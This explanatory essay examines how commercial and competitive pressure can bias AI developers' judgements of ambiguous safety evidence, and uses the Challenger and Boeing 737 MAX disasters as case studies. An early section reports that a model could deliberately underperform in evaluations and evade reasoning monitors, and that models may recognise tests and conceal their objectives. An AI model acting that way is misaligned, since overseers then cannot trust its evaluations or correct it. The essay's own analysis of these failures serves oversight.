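# Commercial and Competitive Pressure on How AI Developers Interpret Ambiguous Safety Evidence

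## What is being judged, and six questions to ask

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the best known. Each judges whether its own new models are safe enough to release, usually while rivals are releasing theirs.

The evidence for that judgement is often ambiguous, meaning that the test results, incidents or expert opinions fit both the claim that a model is safe enough and the claim that it is not. The developer earns money by releasing the model and loses time by holding it back, so it has an incentive to conclude that the model is safe enough. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether that incentive influenced a particular interpretation, and the people who made it may not know either.

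### How a developer tests a model

Most large developers work from a safety framework, a published set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards before training, internal use or release. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and California law now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

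OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the steps in some detail. The company first works out how a model might contribute to severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It then describes tiers of ability for most kinds of risk. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches tier 2 if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches tier 3 if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human intervention.

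Nobody can test for such things directly, since that would mean letting novices try to make a weapon. OpenAI instead uses automated tests as proxies and decides beforehand which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. It adds evidence that takes more resources to gather, such as tests by outside groups and red-teaming, in which experts try to elicit harmful behaviour from the model. Staff then compare the model's abilities with the safeguards and estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If that risk is too high, the company does not release the model until it has added more safeguards.

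Who decides matters as much as the tests. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older rulebook that the company still uses, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The executives who can reject the advice are also responsible for the company's revenue. They also face decisions other than whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model can cause harm well before any customer uses it.

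When a developer releases a model, it also publishes a system card, which describes the tests and the reasons for release. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from this document, which the company wrote itself. A safety case is more demanding. It is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and other safety-critical industries already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

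### Why the results are often ambiguous

A test records what a model did under one set of conditions. The same model may do more with better instructions, better tools or more attempts, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. OpenAI also treats the tests as only proxies for a threshold. Some can help rule out that a model has reached the threshold, but reaching the warning score does not necessarily mean that it has.

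Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), is a good example. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and is open to all users, while Mythos goes to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the biology results from the system card. Sixteen participants used the model on a task about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that people working without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, was 8.4 days.

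Those numbers look alarming, though the 13 were guessing about work they had not tried to do unaided. Other results look reassuring. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model made frequent errors of judgement, such as overrating the novelty of small variations. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but objected that he could not tell what higher number would have led to the opposite conclusion.

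Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that testers pushed GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, to evade its monitors and found that it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. The monitors look for signs of misbehavior in the model's written reasoning, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write anything incriminating there.

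However, OpenAI also reported that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. This could be because Astra behaved better or because it left less for monitors to find. OpenAI favours the first explanation, partly because the evasion appeared largely when testers had instructed the model to evade. OpenAI is probably right, but the number of flags cannot show which explanation is correct. Anthropic expects this kind of difficulty to grow. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company told investors in its prospectus that its models had become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned with human intentions "may decline as a result".

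No single test decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the last step is a judgement. OpenAI calls it a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The company says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it was "unable to rule out" that the model had crossed it. "Unable to rule out" does not specify how much doubt is enough for the stricter classification, so two careful reviewers could draw the line in different places.

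More testing sometimes leads a company to the more alarming conclusion, even under commercial pressure. OpenAI at first thought that Astra might reach Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. After running more evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet that level.

### The commercial position in late 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after what Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, described as the largest public offering on record. The offering and a private share sale alongside it raised about $119.5 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), which also reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI.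 OpenAI has delayed its own listing to the first half of 2027. It has also lowered its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Planned spending is far larger than revenue. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion for scaling AI over the next five years, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Rival companies also release models close together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, OpenAI released Astra two days later, and Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 ten weeks after the 5.1 card.

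Having a stake in a result does not prove that anyone misread it, and some commercial and legal interests favour caution. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of those its conduct materially affects. The company has also warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so a disaster could ruin it. But a disaster may never happen, whereas a delayed model would affect the next quarter's revenue. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves self-improving AI, and it is not prepared to slow down alone.

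### Where pressure can act

Pressure can affect what evidence a developer collects, how its staff weigh that evidence, and how much evidence they require before release. It helps to separate these effects because an outsider has to look for each one in a different place.

Collecting evidence takes time and effort, and a test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. A team that stops early will therefore tend to find less ability than one that continues, and its result will look like good news even if nobody misreads the evidence. Only seven of the twelve frameworks METR compared included an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing. Readers can check for signs of this in the dates of the tests, the hours testers spent and the tools they gave the model.

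People weighing evidence are prone to motivated reasoning, which means favouring the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. They can do this honestly, so a developer's sincerity does not show that its reading is sound. The Mythos 5.2 results include both the 13 participants out of 16 and the 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and someone who hopes to release the model will find it natural to dwell on the 3. Readers can look for motivated reasoning in the system card's argument, especially in how it treats results that do not fit its conclusion.

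A developer can also change the requirement itself. Safeguards are expensive, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. Constantin also reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra had neared the Critical threshold. Anthropic's Risk Report of the same month lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may well improve the rules, and developers need to revise them as they learn, but a revision that coincides with an unfavorable result deserves a closer look. Some frameworks also have a competitor clause that lets the developer change its requirements because of what other developers do.

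Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how an organisation gradually comes to accept departures from its own standard, even if it never revises that standard. She developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in 1986 with a fault that its engineers had seen on earlier flights. Unlike motivated reasoning, which can distort a single decision, normalization of deviance develops over a series of decisions, so anyone looking for it has to compare several releases.

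### The six questions

The questions below draw on the Challenger launch, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, and experiments on motivated reasoning. Readers can use them to examine any single decision about a model.

1. Did the developer write the standard before it knew the result?
2. Did it accept a warning because nothing had yet gone wrong?
3. Who had to prove their case, those who wanted to proceed or those who doubted?
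4. Does the conclusion rest on an assumption that nobody tested, or whose test someone set aside?
5. Did the developer examine welcome and unwelcome results equally hard?
6. Could a bad result have changed the date?

An unfavourable answer is a reason to examine a decision more closely, but it doesn't settle whether the decision was right, because a hurried team can correctly judge a model harmless and a careful team can miss a dangerous ability. Question 3 concerns the burden of proof, meaning which side has to prove its case. When evidence is ambiguous, this often decides the outcome, because the side with the burden loses if neither can prove much.

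Question 6 is the most direct, since a review that could not have changed the release date had no effect on the decision to release. It is also hard to answer from published documents, because a system card comes out with the model and explains why the developer went ahead, but need not explain what would have stopped the release. People inside the company are better placed to answer it. In November 2026, evaluators from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce began work inside OpenAI under the arrangements described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Internal records would also help with question 4, because OpenAI has committed to documenting, for each model it approves, the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold.

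## Challenger: how a known fault came to be accepted

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known for years that the joint did not work as designed. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying. The presidential inquiry led by William Rogers collected the memos, review charts and testimony in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), so outsiders can follow one piece of ambiguous evidence from the first tests to the disaster.

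### The joint

Each booster was a steel tube filled with solid fuel and assembled from four segments. The rim of one segment fitted into a slot in the next, and two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap. Putty was supposed to keep the burning gas off the rubber. At ignition, the rising pressure would push the primary ring into the gap within a fraction of a second, and if that ring failed, the secondary ring would seal it. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring, so any erosion was a departure from the design.

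In 1977 Thiokol filled a case with water under pressure and found that the joint, which should have closed, opened by as much as 52 thousandths of an inch. Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". His branch called proper sealing "mandatory" to prevent leaks of hot gas in a January 1978 memo, and objected in a second memo a year later that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal altogether. Thiokol doubted that the movement mattered, and the design stayed the same.

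NASA at first classified the joint as critical but backed up. In December 1982, after further tests, Marshall conceded that the backup could not be relied on and dropped "backed up" from the classification. The joint now broke a programme rule that such systems must survive a single failure, so NASA headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Many managers still believed in the backup. Glynn Lunney, who had managed the shuttle programme, told the Commission that he had assumed there would be two working seals in all but extreme cases. When Rogers asked whether experience had shown this, Lunney said he knew of no experience that had.

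### Flight by flight

NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after nearly every flight, so inspectors could take the joints apart and measure the damage. Some of it was in the field joints, which workers assembled at the launch site, and some in the joints around the nozzle. These were the flights that changed how people thought about the fault:

| Flight | Joint temperature | What inspectors found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
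|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | Erosion 0.053 inches deep on a field joint's primary ring | Left it out of the next flight's readiness review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Calculated the worst possible erosion and accepted it |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Soot past the primary rings of two field joints, and heat damage to a secondary ring | Judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
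| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | A nozzle joint's primary ring that had never sealed, and erosion of the secondary | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it each time |

The reasoning after 41-B set the pattern for later decisions. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA approved the next flight on that margin of about 5%. The engineers still did not fully understand why the rings eroded, but they had moved from asking that question to asking how much erosion a ring could survive.

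The test used to check the seals was a plausible cause of the damage. Before each flight, technicians blew air into the joint, and the air left holes in the putty that could later focus hot gas onto the O-ring. NASA had raised the air pressure to make the test more reliable. Inspectors had found a damaged field joint on only one of the first nine flights, but after the increase they found one on more than half of the flights. NASA and its contractor Thiokol both knew about the connection and kept the higher pressure.

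Flight 51-C, in January 1985, was the coldest launch so far. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, found that the grease between the rings had turned black "just like coal", because gas had got past the primary ring before it sealed. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. Marshall's 18-page briefing on the problem had shrunk to a single chart by the time it reached the top-level review at headquarters. The chart did not mention temperature and called the risk acceptable, partly because of "redundancy", even though the joint had officially lacked redundancy for more than two years.

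Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring sprang back as the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

The nozzle ring from 51-B had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the maximum the calculations allowed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, which in principle stopped flights until someone had fixed the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had been wrong about the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joint too. He replied that the nozzle ring had probably been faulty from the start, that a weak leak check had missed this,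 and that NASA now used a stronger check. That may have been a reasonable explanation for one ring, but it did not address the general method of accepting erosion.

By then some engineers were alarmed. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his managers of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if they did not put a team on the problem. They set up a team, but its members soon complained that nobody would help them. In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system even though the repair was unfinished. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, gave the Commission his reason: "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem closed five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy called the closure an error, but because of it Challenger flew without even a waiver on record.

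### The evening of 27 January 1986

Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. Boisjoly feared the cold would make the rings too stiff to fill the gap in time, which he compared to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. At about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers in Utah presented their case by telephone to NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, concluded that NASA should not launch with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

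The Rogers Commission took testimony from people on both sides of the call. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past the rings on a flight in October, at 75°F. When the others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that he was "appalled" by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 successful launches under the old rules, and that the new rule might prevent NASA from launching until April.

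Mulloy had a point, because 53°F was only the lowest temperature in past experience, and Thiokol had not asked for such a limit after the flight that set it. But Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, could not see how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel. McDonald called this "asinine", because such a large mass of fuel would cool by only a few degrees even after several hours at 100 below zero.

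Thiokol's booster manager, Joe Kilminster, asked for five minutes off the line, and the company's staff talked among themselves for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they realised they were persuading no one. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend launch. They relied on tests at ordinary temperatures in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it. They also relied on the secondary ring being in position if the primary leaked. NASA also had two successful tests at 30°F, but these used a test rig, not a real joint.

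When Kilminster read out the new recommendation, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Rogers later asked four top officials, including the launch director, whether they had known before the launch that Thiokol had objected, and none had. The Rogers Commission also noted with surprise that nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the call.

The managers had reversed the recommendation on largely the same evidence. Lund later explained that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that its motors were ready to fly, but that evening "the roles kind of switched". He and his colleagues had tried to prove that the motor would fail, but could not. Boisjoly described the same switch.

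No such proof was possible. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints held on the day, so anyone who had "proved" that the seals would fail would have been wrong about most of them. McDonald told the Commission that the data were inconclusive but showed things "going in the wrong direction". Evidence like that is enough to stop a launch when launching requires proof of safety, but not when stopping requires proof of danger.

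### The flights that nobody counted

The argument about temperature that evening depended on a mistake, because the managers compared only the flights with ring damage. Those flights took place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern in the damage, and a leak at 75°F seemed to offset the evidence from the leak at 53°F.

The missing information was in the records of the undamaged flights, all of which launched at 66°F or above. The Commission counted field-joint damage on only 3 of the 20 flights at those temperatures, but on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. Anyone with a list of launches, temperatures and joint damage could have seen the pattern without advanced statistics.

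In a paper published in 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from the 23 earlier launches for which NASA had recovered the boosters to model how the chance of damage changed with temperature. They estimated at least a 13% probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F, the joint temperature at Challenger's launch. If NASA had waited until the joint reached 60°F, the estimate would have been at least 2%. The 13% figure is uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any flight in the data, but NASA did not need a precise figure to make the decision. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol had initially advised waiting until noon or the afternoon.

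Even with a 13% risk, a flight would return safely 87% of the time, so one safe return was only weak evidence that the joint was sound. The 24 safe flights before Challenger were statistically compatible with a loss rate as high as 12%.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman reported that the programme's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought that great care might bring this below 1 in 100. The engineers' estimate turned out to be close. NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights, Challenger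 and, in 2003, Columbia.

Feynman suggested that the managers might have given their number to reassure the government and secure their funding, or that they might have sincerely believed it and had almost no communication with their engineers. He was especially scornful of their claim that the joint had a "safety factor of three" because erosion had gone only a third of the way to failure. He wrote that a new bridge has no safety factor if a crack runs a third of the way through one of its beams, because the beam was never supposed to crack.

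He found the same loosening in the shuttle's main engines. Under the original rule, NASA could certify an engine for a given running time only if two samples had each run twice as long without failure. Turbine blades then cracked, the earliest at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and officials made that time the new limit. They then counted only blades that had broken completely as failures.

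An independent group tested the flight software as a suspicious customer would, treated every error as serious, and showed no sign of lowering its standards. The software team worked under the same agency and launch schedule, so pressure alone can't explain why the known fault in the boosters was accepted.

### The schedule

NASA had promised routine and economical flights, and in 1985 it was planning for 24 a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985, with difficulty, and had scheduled 15 for 1986. The Rogers Commission concluded that the agency could not have kept to that schedule. Crews were losing training time, and workers had taken 45 of the roughly 300 parts Challenger required from other shuttles.

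The pace also meant that NASA reviewed flights before it had learned from the previous ones. Officials held Challenger's readiness review on 15 January, while Columbia was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining Columbia's boosters and found erosion in a field joint after a launch at 58°F. This was evidence of damage on a fourth cold flight, but it came too late for the formal review.

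The Commission took sworn testimony from the people who made the launch decision and found that nobody outside NASA had pressed them to go ahead. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which held its own inquiry, was more willing to blame Congress for its share of the general pressure. Both findings can be true, because managers who have spent years trying to meet a schedule know the consequences of a delay without being told.

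### Drift or gamble?

Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records before she published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She began with the common view that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule, but gave it up when she found that NASA's own rules allowed many of the apparent violations, including the waivers.

Her alternative was normalization of deviance. By her account, the people working on the boosters repeatedly found a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, analysed it, declared the risk acceptable and flew. Each acceptance became the starting point for judging the next sign. The signs also looked weaker at the time than they do in hindsight, because undamaged flights came between them, the cold of January 1985 seemed exceptional, and by the end of that year damage was routine.

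Vaughan thought that two features of the organisation kept this going. First, everyone saw deadlines, tight budgets and imperfect hardware as a normal part of engineering, so working around them did not feel like misconduct. Second, there was what she called structural secrecy, in which a large organisation divides up its information, so senior people see only summaries. In NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she argued that past decisions by politicians and by NASA's engineers and managers had helped to cause both shuttle accidents.

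The record from 1981 to 1985 mostly supports her. The booster group wrote down its reasons and presented them at reviews, and Mulloy imposed the constraint he later waived. Even Boisjoly told the Commission that test results had given him a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal conditions. The senior official who signed the 1983 waiver remembered the boosters as "probably one of the least worrisome things" in the programme.

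Vaughan's account explains the final evening less well. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". The remark about hats fits that reading, and so does the fact that nobody told the top officials about the dispute. McDonald had said that he would not want to explain such a launch to a board of inquiry. Vaughan argued that NASA's culture required engineers to support an argument with numbers, and that Boisjoly had none, so the managers were applying their usual standard to a weak presentation. Hardy also testified that the discussion was like many earlier ones. But Lund and Boisjoly both said that the usual standard had required numbers from the people who wanted to fly. Their testimony is more convincing because Lund was describing his own mistake.

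There is little evidence that anyone on the call thought the shuttle would probably be lost, so calling the decision a "gamble" overstates what the managers knew. It seems more likely that four years of accepting damage to the joint had made it look safe enough for an unhappy customer to sway the decision.

### Applying this to AI developers

Question 2 is whether a developer discounted a warning because nothing had yet gone wrong. NASA's reviewers often accepted damage because it was within the range seen on earlier flights. A developer would reason the same way if it discounted a worrying test result because an earlier model with a similar result had caused no known harm. The lack of known harm is evidence against the warning only if the earlier model would probably have caused harm that someone noticed, had the warning been right.

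For question 3, it helps to ask what the developer would have done if neither side could prove its case. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as over a threshold because it cannot rule that out, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. A developer that releases a model because testers found no conclusive evidence of danger puts that burden on the doubters, as Marshall did. The wording can change from one paragraph of a system card to the next, and this may change which side has to prove its case.

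The comparison with AI developers has limits. NASA's engineering standard allowed no erosion, so an outsider can measure each departure from it in thousandths of an inch. AI developers write and revise their own standards, so a similar drift could happen through new versions of a safety framework, without any waivers. Many of their thresholds also depend on an overall judgement, which is much harder to compare from one release to the next.

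The shuttle was also one design that flew repeatedly, while each AI model is new. A safe record is therefore even weaker evidence for AI than it was for NASA, because the next model may be able to do things the last one could not. Changing models also makes a recurring fault harder to recognise. NASA could recover a booster and inspect the O-rings, but a developer may never learn what a user did with a model's help.

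Test methods, monitoring systems and the staff who interpret the results do carry over from one model to the next, and their known weaknesses are the closest equivalent to the eroded rings. For example, a developer might report in successive system cards that its models may recognise when they are being tested, yet rely on those tests to justify each release. A reader can then check whether the developer has done anything about the problem or has simply become used to it.

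## The 737 MAX: how cost targets shaped the safety analysis

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people aboard the two planes died. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's weak point was an assumption about how quickly pilots would react, whereas Challenger's fault was in a part that inspectors could remove and measure.

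The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an 18-month investigation and an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its judgements about motive therefore call for more caution than the e-mails and test records it quotes.

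### A rival's aircraft and a training target

In December 2010 Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing was inclined to respond with a new aircraft, and in January 2011 the head of its airliner division told staff that he did not expect to put new engines on the existing 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned Boeing's chief executive that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. In July American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft but also committed to 100 737s with new engines, which Boeing had by then decided to offer. An industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft.

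Airlines save money if their pilots can switch to a new version of an aircraft without training in a simulator. The FAA sets the training for such a switch at one of five levels, from A, which can consist of reading a bulletin, to E, which requires a full flight simulator or a real aircraft. Boeing wanted nothing above Level B, which pilots can complete on a computer. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that this was a "design objective".

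In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines that would reduce the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or nearly $400 million if Southwest exercised every option.

The target influenced the design. In 2013 managers rejected a computer-based airspeed indicator that Boeing already used on its 787, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. In July 2014 Boeing announced that existing 737 pilots would not need a simulator course. The FAA did not decide the question until August 2016, when it provisionally agreed and estimated that the computer course would take about two hours. In March 2017 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, wrote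 of a possible simulator requirement, "Boeing will not allow that to happen."

### What MCAS did

The 737 sits low to the ground, and the MAX's new engines were too big to hang where the old ones had. Engineers mounted them further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift. At high angles, engine thrust tended to push the MAX's nose up further. In one test manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column slacken, though FAA rules required smooth resistance. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System.

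MCAS took a reading from an angle-of-attack sensor on the side of the nose. If the angle was too high, the flight computer moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. If the reading stayed high, MCAS could do this again. The MAX had two sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and switched sides between flights. One faulty sensor could therefore cause MCAS to keep pushing the nose down until the pilots cut electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches.

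Faulty sensors were not rare. The sensors stick out from the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker. It used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

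At first, the MAX's version of MCAS worked only at high speeds, in conditions rare on passenger flights, and could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but did not redo its analysis of what would happen if components failed. Teal, who approved the change, told the committee that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

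Aircraft makers classify each possible failure by how bad its effects would be, and more severe failures require stronger protection. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Boeing therefore did not have to give MCAS a second sensor. The classification made sense only if pilots could deal with the failure quickly.

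### Four seconds, or more than ten

FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a failure within four seconds. On 1 November 2012, a Boeing engineer e-mailed two test pilots about a simulator session on this failure. One test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic" because by then he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast.

Boeing's records gave the typical reaction time as about four seconds, and one slow response does not prove that figure wrong. But the classification had to hold for slow crews too, since thousands of crews would fly the aircraft for decades. The pilot who reacted slowly was also a professional tester in a simulator, and an airline pilot who had never heard of MCAS could easily do worse.

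In July 2015 Boeing recorded the result in an internal document on MCAS's requirements, and it appeared in at least six versions up to June 2018. The version dated 30 March 2016, the day Boeing's executives approved the stronger MCAS, contains both the new limit of 2.5 degrees and the ten-second result. The simulator session had taken place more than three years earlier, before Boeing let MCAS move the stabiliser four times as far, so the document should have prompted somebody to run the test again. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots about the result. Boeing replied that no rule had required it to.

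Engineers had other chances to notice the problem. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". On a test flight in June 2016, MCAS repeatedly worked against a pilot trying to trim the aircraft, and the same engineer raised concerns again. A colleague wrote, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor was faulty. Another thought this was not a safety matter, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Participants in a review meeting then called the problem an "easy fix" with "no real requirement violation", and Boeing left the design as it was.

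In 2013 a group of other employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", so they agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the 737's existing speed trim system. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after the executives approved the stronger MCAS, Forkner asked the FAA for permission to remove it from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who approved the request did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

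Boeing was thus relying on pilots to recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds while withholding information that would have helped them. There is good evidence that cost drove the decision to withhold that information, because the 2013 records mention cost explicitly. There is less evidence of why nobody acted on the ten-second result. The reason may simply be that the result threatened a goal everyone knew about and no rule required anyone to follow it up.

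### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA lets manufacturers do much of the certification work. It authorises some of their employees to check designs on its behalf. These representatives are supposed to put the FAA's interests first, although the manufacturer pays them. By November 2016 the FAA had handed 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept control of two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but delegated approval of both in the last months before certification.

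At least four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about the ten-second result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. One of them had approved the plan to describe MCAS as part of speed trim. The engineer who asked about the single sensor was also a representative, and his concerns also stayed inside the company.

A Boeing survey of its representatives in November 2016 may help to explain this. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey was not specifically about MCAS, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Still, delegation depended on these representatives being independent, and Boeing had the results four months before the FAA certified the aircraft.

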